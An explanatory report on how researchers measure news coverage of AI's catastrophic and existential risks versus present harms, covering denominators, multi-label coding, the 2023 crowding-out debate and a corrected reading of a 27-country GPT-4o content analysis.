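# Catastrophic risk and present harms in AI news: how much coverage each received

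## How a share of news coverage is counted

Some news articles about the dangers of artificial intelligence deal with the chance that AI could wipe out humanity or escape human control. Others deal with present harms, such as biased software, lost jobs, faked videos and the energy and water that data centres consume. Critics in AI ethics argue that coverage of catastrophic risk crowded out reporting on present harms, while others reply that catastrophic risk was never more than a small part of the news. Several teams of researchers have counted articles to test these claims. Their percentages are hard to compare because the teams used different lists of dangers and divided their counts by different totals.

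### The dangers and how researchers file them

Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk includes existential risk, along with survivable dangers on the scale of mass death or loss of human control. For example, an engineered pandemic that killed millions would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it.

The threshold for a catastrophe is a matter of choice, and California's SB 53, a law on the developers of the most powerful models, sets it low. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological,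 radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

Loss of control needs its own definition because news studies often file it under existential risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Such scenarios vary in severity, and only some experts think they could end in extinction. The report's chapter on the subject concentrates on AI systems that actively undermine human control. It sets aside passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer have control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both kinds in its definition.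 A newspaper feature about officials who let software make their decisions could therefore count as a loss-of-control story under the Singapore Consensus definition but fall outside the scope of the report's chapter.

Present harms are those that AI already causes or is starting to cause, such as bias, lost jobs, misinformation, privacy violations and environmental damage. "Present" describes a harm's timing and "catastrophic" its size, so a danger such as unemployment can be both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online labour platform where, four months after the release of ChatGPT, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. That present harm is modest, but according to the same chapter, some economists think AI able to outdo people at nearly every task could severely reduce wages and employment. An article headed "AI is coming for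 your job" could be about either harm or both, which makes it hard to classify.

Researchers settle such cases with a risk taxonomy, a list of categories into which they sort what they read. Two taxonomies matter most for the news counts. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built the first, known as the MIT list after the university where the project is based. In *The AI Risk Repository*, they collected 74 existing lists and frameworks, which named 1,725 risks in total, and grouped those risks into seven domains. They did so partly because people use one name for different risks. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) built the second in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They started from a taxonomy based on government and company policies and added categories,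 including existential risk, when they found harms in the news that it did not cover. The two lists deal with four borderline dangers as follows.

| Danger | MIT list (Slattery and colleagues) | 27-country list (Allaham and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted bioweapons | Malicious actors and misuse; or AI system safety, if the story is about a model's dangerous capabilities | Content safety, alongside hate speech and sexual images |
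| Mass unemployment | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Societal risks |
| Autonomous weapons | Malicious actors and misuse | Content safety, if the story is about AI in warfare; operational misuse, if it is about an unsafe autonomous system |
| Election deepfakes | Malicious actors and misuse | Societal risks |

Neither list has a category for catastrophic risk as a whole. On the MIT list, a story about a designed pathogen can fall under the same category as one about a phone scam, and readers can't separate the two using the published totals. The 27-country list has a separate category for existential risk, but weapons are in a different category, so the existential share is a minimum for all catastrophic risk, barring classification errors.

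### From a pile of articles to a percentage

The figures come from content analysis, in which researchers sort a defined set of texts, called the corpus, into categories by fixed rules and count the results. To assemble a corpus, several teams searched GDELT, a public database that indexes online news worldwide, for articles containing any of a list of keywords. The choice of keywords affects the result. The forty or so that Allaham and colleagues used include "ChatGPT" and "artificial intelligence", but also "virtual reality", "self-driving car" and "weapons system". An article included because it mentions a virtual-reality headset adds to the total but is unlikely to add to the count for extinction.

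Human coders can carefully read several hundred articles, but researchers now use language models to classify tens of thousands. The 27-country study ran OpenAI's GPT-4o over its corpus in three passes. The first identified articles that described any effect of an AI system, the second summarized each negative effect in one sentence, and the third gave each summary one label from the list of risks.

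Two numbers show how well such a sorting went. Precision is the fraction of items put in a category that belong there. Recall is the fraction of items belonging there that the sorter found. To measure them, two of the researchers labelled 1,060 of the harm sentences by hand and compared their labels with the model's. They had marked 38 sentences as existential. The model's recall on that category was 0.95, which means that it caught about 36 of the 38. Its precision was 0.75, so those 36 made up only three quarters of the 48 or so sentences that it placed there. The general rule is

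$$\frac{\text{number the sorter counts}}{\text{true number}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}},$$

which comes to about 1.27 here. On this sample, the model counted roughly a quarter more existential risk than the people did. A category with high precision and poor recall would err the other way, and its share would come out too low.

Most of the large counts use multi-label coding, which counts an article once under every risk it mentions. An article that discusses deepfakes, layoffs and extinction adds one to each of three categories, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) applies the MIT list of risks to news from six countries, and its seven shares for American articles sum to about 152%.

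Whether an article can have more than one label matters for the argument about crowding out. With multiple labels, the shares for extinction and bias can rise together, because one article can count toward both. If each article had to go into exactly one category, a rise in the share for extinction would necessarily lower the combined share of everything else, whatever editors had done.

### One hundred articles

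Suppose a newspaper group publishes 100 articles about AI in a month. Forty mention some harm, and four of those mention extinction. The extinction share is 4% if the denominator is all AI articles, or 10% if it is only the articles that mention a harm.

Counting statements or words instead of articles changes the share again. Suppose three of the four articles are business stories that each include one sentence, about 33 words long, saying that some scientists fear for humanity's survival. The fourth is a 1,500-word feature on the subject, with "extinction" in its headline. Suppose also that the 40 harm articles contain 120 separate statements of harm, six of which concern extinction, and that all 100 articles total 80,000 words.

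| Unit and denominator | Extinction | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles, out of those that mention a harm | 4 | 40 | 10% |
| Statements of harm | 6 | 120 | 5% |
| Articles, out of all AI articles | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Words in all AI articles | 1,600 | 80,000 | 2% |
| Headlines of all AI articles | 1 | 100 | 1% |

All five figures are correct for the same month of news. In real corpora, too, a topic's share of coverage depends on how it is counted. The best-known figure for existential risk comes from the 27-country study, where the topic appears in about 7% of the articles that report a harm. Counted by individual statements of harm, its share is about 3.5%.

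Each denominator suits a different question. Dividing by all AI articles shows how often a reader of AI news will come across extinction. Much of that news has little to do with danger. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites research from 2018 in which nearly 60% of British articles on AI were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. Dividing by articles that mention a harm shows which dangers journalists write about when they cover dangers. This second measure is better for testing the charge that coverage of one danger crowds out coverage of another, because that charge is about the balance between dangers. The first is better for testing the complaint that AI news as a whole is obsessed with doom. People who quote the 10% and people who quote the 4% may therefore agree about what the news contains.

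There is no fixed rate for converting a share of harm articles into a share of all AI articles. In the 27-country corpus, 16,312 of 42,853 AI articles reported a harm, or 38%. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, used nearly the same keywords and found negative impacts in 17,590 of 91,930 articles, or 19%. An extinction share of 10% among harm articles would equal 3.8% of all AI articles in the first corpus and 1.9% in the second. A percentage is therefore close to useless without a stated denominator, and percentages with different denominators cannot be compared on the same chart.

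### Prominence, share and volume

In the invented month, the long feature counted as one article, and so did each of the three stray sentences. Most of the studies likewise put an article in a category if it reports at least one risk of that type. Allaham and colleagues asked GPT-4o for all the negative impacts in a text, however briefly the journalist mentioned them. The software that collected the articles saved their titles and text, which don't show whether a story led the site that day or sat at the bottom of the technology section, or how many people opened it. Each article also counts the same regardless of its outlet's reach. In the six-country corpus, CNN contributed 161 articles and the conservative site Hot Air 130.

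Article counts ignore prominence, meaning a story's placement, length and audience, so they can err in either direction. They overstate extinction's place in the news if it mostly appears as a closing remark in articles about something else, and understate it if it appears in a few widely read cover stories. Headline counts partly account for prominence, since editors use headlines to signal what a story is about, but they miss dangers mentioned only in the body of the article.

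Share also differs from volume, the number of articles. Suppose that a year later the same newspaper group publishes 500 articles about AI in a month, and ten of them mention extinction. The share has halved, from 4% to 2%, while the number of articles mentioning extinction has more than doubled, from four to ten. It would be fair to say either that extinction is fading from AI news or that it is getting more coverage than before. If the group publishes 10,000 articles a month on all subjects in both years, extinction's share of its whole output has risen from 0.04% to 0.1%. People who follow the news in general would therefore see the subject more often, even though those who seek out AI stories would find it in a smaller fraction of them.

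In the same example, suppose 38 of the first 100 articles mentioned a present harm, and 150 of the later 500 did. The share dropped from 38% to 30%, while the volume nearly quadrupled. People who believe in crowding out can cite the falling share, and doubters can cite the rising volume, but neither figure shows whether coverage of extinction caused less coverage of present harms than there would otherwise have been. Without the extinction stories, the group might have run 200 articles on present harms instead of 150. It might equally have run 120, if alarm about extinction persuaded its editors to assign more reporters to AI, some of whom then wrote about bias and layoffs. The drop in share is consistent with both possibilities, and also with extinction having had no effect while product launches and share prices filled most of the 400 additional articles.

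Even a fall in the number of articles on present harms would not show that extinction coverage caused it, since an election or a war can also reduce technology coverage. Extinction stories could also have displaced others despite making up a small share of coverage. Ten articles out of 500 could do so if they took the front-page slots that an editor was willing to give to the dangers of AI. To identify the cause, researchers need a comparison that indicates how much coverage present harms would have received without the extinction stories. They can check whether reporting on present harms dipped in weeks when an outside event set off a burst of extinction stories, or whether it grew more slowly at outlets that covered extinction than at similar outlets that did not.

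## The claim that doom crowded out present harms, and the claim that it stayed marginal

The complaint that talk of extinction crowds out other subjects developed in the spring and summer of 2023, in response to three warnings. On 28 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, resigned from Google and warned that machines could surpass humans and learn to destroy them. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it.

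### What the critics feared would suffer

Most of the critics who responded were worried about regulation. Three days after the pause letter appeared, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), whose 2021 paper the letter cited, published a rebuttal, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that its "fearmongering and AI hype" steered discussion towards imaginary digital minds. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make developers document their training data and answer for what their products put out. They mentioned the press only once, when they said the letter's "positive media coverage" dismayed them. They were objecting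 to the tone of the reporting on one letter, and did not say whether editors dropped other stories to make room for it.

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher and the president of the Signal Foundation, made the complaint several times that spring. In Fast Company Middle East's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she dismissed Hinton's alarm as a distraction from more pressing threats. In *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*, Meyer (2023) reported that Whittaker used her keynote at a Berlin conference in June to voice her suspicion of an attempt to divert attention from bias, disinformation and surveillance to threats that may never arrive. The same month, she described extinction talk as a ghost story that was hijacking attention "around what is the problem that regulation needs to solve".

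The editors of the scientific journal *Nature* made a similar argument in June 2023. Their editorial's headline, quoted in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors wrote that such talk suits the technology companies and "hinders effective regulation of the societal harms AI is causing right now". They were addressing talk in general, including the news, but the harm they named was again to regulation.

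In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an essay that AIPressRoom reposted, Joy Buolamwini argued that playing down existing harms in favour of hypothetical ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, also wrote that she did not oppose preventing fatal AI systems, and pointed to the campaign for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, spoke in June 2023 of a "sci-fi narrative" that distracts people from tractable problems they could start working on at once.

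People in the industry said much the same. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, called debates about a superintelligent takeover an absurd use of "the public's mindspace". In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, warned against letting nearer problems be "crowded out by a lot of speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions", which came closest to the phrase that later became common. Critics of the industry tended to suspect an ulterior motive. According to CJR's *Q&A* (2023), Emily Bender, who co-wrote the March rebuttal, tweeted that "AI bros" shout about a monster to distract everyone from their own practices. Other critics thought the alarm was sincere and its side effects unintended. Crowding out could happen either way, and article counts can't show anyone's motives.

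Critics less often blame journalists themselves. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes about technology coverage, does so most directly. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she recalls that doomsday scenarios "flooded" the media in 2023, and cites a *Time* cover from that June with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY". According to Nielsen, she holds that such journalism in effect diverts attention from discrimination, inequality and AI's harm to the environment. *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a University of Washington press release about a paper by academic ethicists, also blames reporters who invite predictions of disaster and the technology leaders who make them.

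Counting articles can directly test Weiss-Blatt's version of the charge. The counts are relevant to Whittaker's and Buolamwini's versions only if coverage influences what legislators and funders do. A senator who has heard about extinction from a lobbyist may neglect biased hiring software even if newspapers have covered it thoroughly.

### The argument from finite attention

The fullest account of how the distraction might work appeared in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, three Montreal academics and a Google vice president start from the limits of institutions. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to gather around a few subjects. If extinction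 becomes one of society's highest priorities, the four conclude, attention and resources will necessarily move away from workers, privacy, biased decisions and authoritarian uses of AI. They hardly mention journalists. Applied to the news, their argument needs three premises:

1. Newsrooms and their audiences have a limited amount of attention to give to AI.
2. Extinction stories take attention that would have gone to AI's present harms, and not to product launches or unrelated news.
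3. Governments and companies do less about present harms when those harms get less coverage.

Newsroom capacity is limited in the short run. *The Case for Journalism on AI* cites the journalist Shakeel Hashim's estimate that only about 20 people worldwide cover AI full-time, and roughly 100 part-time. When the extinction statement came out, a paper with one AI reporter would probably have assigned that reporter to it and postponed their other work. Over a year, capacity is much more flexible. The same article describes AI as one of the few subjects on which newsrooms are trying to expand, and a run of dramatic stories might persuade an editor to hire.

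Price and Connelly, both of whom have led the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, reject the idea that people have a fixed amount of attention to divide between the two sorts of danger. They call it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. They add that the dangers are connected, since algorithms that addict people to their devices may worsen a mental health crisis, which would make every other threat harder to deal with. This is a good reply to a claim about what people can care about, but it is weaker against a claim about newsrooms, because an editor who worries about both dangers may have only one reporter free to cover them.

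The premise about what gets displaced is the most open to challenge of the three. Richards and colleagues weaken it themselves, because they also expect a focus on extinction to draw attention away from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration. To the extent that extinction stories replace stories about climate change or a new phone, they don't reduce coverage of AI's present harms. Most AI articles in the 27-country corpus reported no harm, so an extinction story that replaced another AI story at random usually wouldn't have reduced that coverage either.

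A defender of the claim that doom crowded out present harms could argue that an editor who has just run a long piece on the dangers of AI will be reluctant to run another that week, so stories about extinction and bias compete for the same slot while product news is unaffected. Weiss-Blatt offers a reason why extinction would win. A *Guardian* journalist reported that his article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as the one on best-case scenarios, and Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* site the day it appeared. These examples show that frightening stories attract readers, but not that extinction attracts more of them than a frightening story about police face recognition, because the *Guardian* comparison was between bad outcomes and good ones.

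Extinction stories may also bring present harms into the news. When the Center for AI Safety released its statement, its director, Dan Hendrycks, named systemic bias, misinformation and cyberattacks as further risks that need addressing, and CNN (2023) printed his remarks. Bender's tweet about monsters reached readers of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* through an article on the extinction statement. Fast Company Middle East introduced its interview with Whittaker by mentioning Hinton's resignation. Whittaker might have got an interview that month anyway, so these examples prove little about the overall balance, but they show how extinction stories can give journalists an occasion to mention other concerns. Even Richards and colleagues concede that discussing rogue superintelligence could usefully draw the public's attention to AI safety, though they worry that such an emotive subject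 may backfire.

The four do claim that putting existential risk first may impair work on known risks, while "the converse is not true". Their reason is that a policy limiting the open release of models, designed to prevent an uncontrollable AI, might get in the way of rules for transparency or against monopolies, whereas work on today's manipulative chatbots would also help against a manipulative superintelligence. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, agree that fixing present problems may help prevent extinction, but they conclude that people should discuss both. This asymmetry doesn't seem to apply to news space. A feature on biased software takes up space just as one on extinction does, so if the two topics compete at all, each should be able to displace the other.

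Evidence from the autumn of 2023 both supports and undercuts the premise that less coverage of a harm leads to less action on it. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October after months of extinction warnings, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. A few days later the British government held its AI Safety Summit, where three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects related to extinction or catastrophe. The organisers said existing international and national processes were better suited to the other harms. Myers West and Kak noted in *The AI debate is happening in a cocoon* that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had warned before the summit that humanity could lose control of AI completely. Neither event shows whether news coverage influenced policy. Contributors to Scientific American described a more direct route, in which company executives met Biden in person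 and the labs' own research reports "misdirect regulatory attention". Policy could be distorted in this way without any change in news coverage.

Calling coverage of extinction risk a distraction also implies that present harms matter more, and the two sides disagree about how large the danger of extinction is. Richards and colleagues compare the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the loss from being wrong is infinite. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero outweighs everything else, which they consider a reason to distrust the calculation. They point out that societies spend little on deflecting asteroids, though an asteroid could end the species. Price and Connelly apply a rule from safety engineering that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely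 ignore it. Content analysis can help establish whether coverage of extinction displaced stories about bias, but not whether that was a mistake, since someone who accepts Price and Connelly's rule and thinks extinction is a real possibility could consider it good editing.

### The claim that catastrophic risk stayed marginal

Few people have said outright that catastrophic risk stayed marginal in AI news. The clearest statement comes from Allaham and colleagues, who counted coverage across 27 countries. In January 2025 they described existential risks as "a small but not entirely insignificant part" of reporting on AI, and added that journalists appeared more concerned with tangible risks already being felt than with what public figures say about superintelligence. Neither side had a count like this in 2023, when the argument was most heated. Horvathova, in a London School of Economics dissertation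 on British coverage, remarks that research had looked at how the media portray AI in general but had neglected existential risk.

Other writers have made a similar claim, usually as a complaint. On the day of the extinction statement, CNN's media newsletter complained that news organisations were treating it as "just another headline" and that some major ones had no article about it on their homepages. The newsletter compared this to the early weeks of the Covid pandemic, when newsrooms covered the virus without conveying how serious it was. Hashim made a similar comparison with climate change in Transformer's *The media needs to start taking AGI seriously*, which carries highlights from an essay he wrote for Nieman Lab. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks.) He argued that journalists failed to treat climate change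 with enough urgency after a NASA scientist warned the US Senate about it in 1988, and that most of them now greet AGI with what the Nieman Lab version calls "an eyeroll and a scoff".

Like Weiss-Blatt's claim, these are impressions, though she wanted less coverage and these people wanted more. Their impressions also concern urgency and prominence. A site could publish an article on the extinction statement but keep it off the homepage, which would add to extinction's share of coverage while confirming CNN's complaint. The scoffing journalists Hashim describes might write about extinction often to ridicule it.

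Research on what AI news is mostly about provides a second line of support. Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, reviewed that research and concluded that coverage is "anything but dominated by negative angles and critical voices". The 2018 British study that tied nearly 60% of articles to industry products and announcements also found that industry supplied 33% of the distinct sources quoted or cited, almost twice as many as universities did. A Canadian team found that the press there covered AI more as business than as science and that established outlets carried very few critical voices. Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors reviewed 30 published studies and found mostly positive evaluations of AI and an economic framing.

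The predominance of cheerful business stories in AI news is a reasonable basis for inferring that catastrophic risk received little coverage in 2018, but a shaky one for 2023. Nielsen notes that most of these studies came before the surge in coverage of generative AI. He adds that early work on British headlines about the newer systems found warnings of "imminent and systemic dangers" alongside the promises, which he considers closer to what Weiss-Blatt describes. Also, some of the most prominent people warning of extinction in 2023 ran AI companies. The 2018 method could have classified an article about Sam Altman signing the extinction statement as industry-led, because both the source and the announcement came from industry. A high share of industry-led coverage is therefore compatible with a high share of coverage about catastrophic risk.

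Later writers added the claim that catastrophic risk was prominent in 2023 and marginal afterwards. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) recalls a time when everyone in AI seemed to want to talk about existential risk, before people "moved on" to using AI for work and children's parties. Discussion picked up again in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an "esoteric debate" becoming a question for millions, and writers such as Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, renewed the charge that catastrophic risk distracts from present harms.

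### What each claim predicts

Suppose that a newspaper publishes *E* articles on extinction and *P* articles on present harms, and that no article covers both. Let *d* be the number of present-harm articles lost for each extinction article published. Without the extinction coverage the paper would have run *P* + *dE* articles on present harms, so the fraction it lost is

$$\frac{dE}{P + dE}.$$

The marginality claim is that *E* is small compared with the total, and the crowding-out claim is that *d* is greater than zero. If extinction stories lead editors to commission more work on present harms, *d* is negative.

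A newspaper that runs 100 articles on harms might have seven about extinction, about the proportion in the 27-country study. If each of the seven displaced one article on present harms, the newspaper lost 7% of its coverage of them. A small share of extinction articles therefore means a small loss, provided that each displaces only one article. If each was a long feature that took as much reporting time as three ordinary stories, the loss rises to 18%. If each instead prompted an additional article on present harms, the newspaper ran 8% more of them than it otherwise would have.

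The sign of *d* does not depend on the size of *E*, so the two claims can be true or false in any combination. The table shows four imaginary newspapers, each of which would have published 100 articles on present harms in a year without extinction coverage. Extinction coverage counts as "marginal" if it makes up less than 10% of harm articles. That threshold is arbitrary, because the people who call the share small have not said how large it would have to be to change their minds.

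| Newspaper | Extinction articles | Present-harm articles | Extinction's share | Crowding out? | Marginal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 95 | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| B | 5 | 102 | 5% | No | Yes |
| C | 50 | 60 | 45% | Yes | No |
| D | 50 | 120 | 29% | No | No |

Newspapers A and B would look almost identical in a content analysis, although one lost stories on present harms and the other gained them.

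Still, the two claims imply different patterns that researchers can look for. They could check whether reporting on present harms dipped after the warnings of spring 2023, but the effect of the warnings would be hard to isolate. OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March, two weeks before the pause letter, and a major product launch can increase every kind of AI coverage at once. Researchers could also compare individual articles. If extinction and bias compete for space, articles that mention extinction should mention bias less often than other articles of the same length about AI harms. If one subject leads journalists to the other, articles that mention extinction should mention bias more often.

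If the marginality claim is right, catastrophic risk should have a low share both of all AI articles and of those that report a harm. The strong form of the claim also implies few headlines and front pages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to communicate AI risk, casts doubt on that implication by finding that authority figures' warnings received "much prominent news coverage". The strong form should also hold in the busiest months, which a long-term average can hide. For example, if extinction appeared in 30% of harm articles for two months and 4% for the other 22, and the number of harm articles stayed level, the two-year average would be about 6%. Someone who remembers the headlines of May and June 2023 and someone who reads only that average could describe the coverage differently and both be accurate.

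## News from 27 countries, 2022 to 2024

The 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues bears more directly on both claims than any other count of AI news. They collected English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and found existential risk in 7.24% of those that reported a negative effect of AI. This supports the view that catastrophic risk stayed marginal. But critics of doom coverage can also cite the study, because existential risk appeared in more than half as many articles as bias did, and in almost four times as many as AI's damage to the environment.

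### From 1.2 million links to 16,312 articles

The team searched GDELT for each keyword, day by day, and got 1,218,058 links. Fewer than 4% of them ended up in the corpus.

| Step | Articles left | Outlets left |
|---|---|---|
| Search GDELT for AI keywords | 1,218,058 | 21,383 |
| Keep national news outlets | 235,636 | 600 |
| Keep outlets with a left-to-right political rating | 163,314 | 277 |
| Download the text | 42,853 | 168 |
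| Keep articles that describe any effect of AI | 32,439 | |
| Keep articles that describe a negative effect | 16,312 | |

To exclude company and technical blogs, the team kept only sites on a list of national outlets from Media Cloud, a project that catalogues news sources. They used ratings from Media Bias Fact Check, which places news sites on a political scale, to compare left-wing and right-wing outlets. They dropped the sites it classes as satire, conspiracy, questionable or "pro-science", and excluding the last group may have removed some specialist reporting on AI. Their software then failed to download nearly three quarters of the remaining articles, mostly because of paywalls, sign-up walls and dead links. As a result, the sample had no articles from 109 of the 277 rated outlets.

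GPT-4o did the last two steps. It found some effect of AI, good or bad, in about three quarters of the 42,853 articles, and a negative effect in half of those. The study's main percentages are shares of the 16,312 articles that mention a negative effect.

The pooled figures are less global than the number of countries suggests. American outlets supplied 43% of the 42,853 articles, Indian outlets 12% and British outlets 11%. Icelandic outlets supplied six articles and Latin American outlets none.

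### What counts as existential

GPT-4o summarised the negative effects in 47,731 one-sentence statements, about 2.9 per article. Allaham and colleagues used the same method in their six-country study, where they compared 50 articles with their summaries and judged the summaries sound for 48 of them.

The team first tried to sort the statements with software that groups similar sentences, but the groups tended to share a use of AI rather than a type of harm. So two researchers developed the final categories while labelling the sample of 1,060 statements by hand, and GPT-4o applied them to the whole corpus.

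The study started from the taxonomy in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, for which Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024) extracted 314 types of risk from eight government policies and 16 company policies. Existential risk is not among its four top-level categories, perhaps partly because of the documents they chose. Zeng and colleagues wanted rules that companies enforce on users, so they left out the policies in which AI developers commit to checking a new model for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, before releasing it. The company documents they used mostly list what people may not do with a model. Weapons therefore come under content safety, in a subcategory called "violence and extremism" that also covers extremist propaganda and AI in warfare.

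Allaham and colleagues added a category for existential risk, which covers the potential "extinction of humanity or collapse of human civilization" due to AI. The definition doesn't mention loss of control, so a story about a system that evades its developers without threatening civilisation could fall under another label, such as safety risks. An article about a chemical or biological weapon made with AI's help counts as existential only if it also says that humanity or civilisation might not survive.

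In the GPT-4o instructions that Allaham and colleagues printed, the label "existential_threats" has a definition that belongs to a different category, ethical risks, and concerns unequal access to AI, fairness and transparency. The error may be only in the paper. If GPT-4o did receive the wrong definition, it seems to have relied on the label's name, since it found nearly all the existential statements in the hand-labelled sample. The wrong definition could still have led it to label some complaints about fairness as existential.

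### The shares

An article can report several harms, so the six main shares add up to 115%. The table also gives each share as a number of articles and as a percentage of all AI articles.

| Type of harm | Share of harm articles | Articles (approx.) | Share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | 8,250 | 19.3% |
| – of which economic | 25.3% | 4,130 | 9.6% |
| – of which deception and manipulation | 18.5% | 3,020 | 7.0% |
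| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | 5,370 | 12.5% |
| – of which privacy | 13.6% | 2,220 | 5.2% |
| – of which discrimination and bias | 13.0% | 2,120 | 4.9% |
| Cognitive (mental health, over-reliance, loss of human qualities) | 14.2% | 2,320 | 5.4% |
| Content safety | 8.29% | 1,350 | 3.2% |
| Existential | 7.24% | 1,180 | 2.8% |
| Environmental | 1.86% | 300 | 0.7% |

Existential risk, meaning extinction or the collapse of civilisation, appeared in 7.24% of the 16,312 articles that reported a harm, or about one in 14. That is about 1,180 articles, or about 2.8% of the full corpus of 42,853 (one in 36).

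The ratios between subjects are the same whichever denominator one uses. Existential risk appeared in 56% as many articles as bias (7.24 divided by 13.0), 29% as many as economic harm (which includes lost jobs), and 3.9 times as many as environmental harm.

GPT-4o labelled 1,647 statements as existential, in about 1,180 articles. Since each of these articles had at least one such statement, at most about 470 could have had more, so at least 60% had just one. Some of those were probably business stories with a closing remark about existential risk. Others could have been long features on extinction, because GPT-4o was supposed to describe each negative effect in a single sentence, however much space the journalist gave it.

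About a third of the statements are missing from the table because the team published the share of articles for only six of its 12 broad categories. The other six cover chatbots that make things up, misuse in fields such as medicine and law, security flaws, bad regulation, unequal access, awkward products and the concentration of power. Several of these are among the present harms that critics say the press neglected, so adding up only the published categories would understate coverage of present harms.

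### Present harms together and apart

Existential risk received much less coverage than all other harms combined. About 15,130 of the 16,312 articles reported only other harms, nearly 13 for every article that mentioned existential risk. Statements about other harms outnumbered those about existential risk by about 28 to 1.

Existential risk looks much more prominent when compared with each present harm separately. The researchers sorted the hand-labelled sample into 30 detailed categories of harm, and existential risk came eighth with 38 statements, one more than bias and well ahead of mental health (20), the environment (18) and hateful content (16). When they merged these into 12 broad categories, existential risk was still eighth, but now in the bottom half of the list. Its relative position depends on how finely the other harms are divided, as well as on how much coverage it received.

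The fair way to group present harms depends on the complaint. Most of the critics in 2023, including Gebru, Bender and colleagues, spoke of present harms as a whole. The charge that extinction stories swamped reporting on them looks weak, because those harms together received close to 13 times as much coverage as extinction. On these numbers, though, a campaigner against the energy and water use of data centres could rightly complain that extinction got several times as much coverage as that issue.

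Comparisons with single harms also tend to exaggerate the relative coverage of existential risk, because the researchers divided present harms into 29 detailed categories but kept existential risk as one. If they had split it into hostile takeover by AI and gradual collapse of institutions, for example, each would have ranked lower.

Including survivable catastrophes would raise the share somewhat. In the hand-labelled sample, 12 of the 37 content-safety statements concerned violence and extremism. If the same proportion holds for articles, about 2.7% of harm articles belong in that subcategory. Adding all of them to the existential articles, assuming no overlap, gives a rough estimate of 10%. The subcategory includes propaganda and ordinary military uses of AI, which inflates the estimate. But the estimate also omits catastrophic cyberattacks, because they would fall under criminal activities,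 which the team filed with legal and rights-related risks. Even so, catastrophic risk would have to be very common in those other categories to come close to economic harm, at 25%.

### Correcting for GPT-4o's mistakes

The 7.24% is GPT-4o's raw count, and GPT-4o made plenty of mistakes. Over all categories it agreed with the human label on 64% of the 1,060 statements. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), a paper on statistical methods, warns that publishing precision and recall does little to protect a study from wrong results. It recommends using the hand-labelled items to correct the estimates. Allaham and colleagues published enough detail for a simple correction, which multiplies each share by precision and divides it by recall. For existential risk this gives

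$$7.24\% \times \frac{0.75}{0.95} \approx 5.7\%,$$

or about 930 articles, which is 2.2% of all AI articles. The same correction lowers most of the other shares too.

| Type of harm | Precision | Recall | Published share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | 0.69 | 0.82 | 50.6% | 42.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | 0.67 | 0.77 | 32.9% | 28.6% |
| Cognitive | 0.65 | 0.77 | 14.2% | 12.0% |
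| Content safety | 0.58 | 0.70 | 8.29% | 6.9% |
| Existential | 0.75 | 0.95 | 7.24% | 5.7% |
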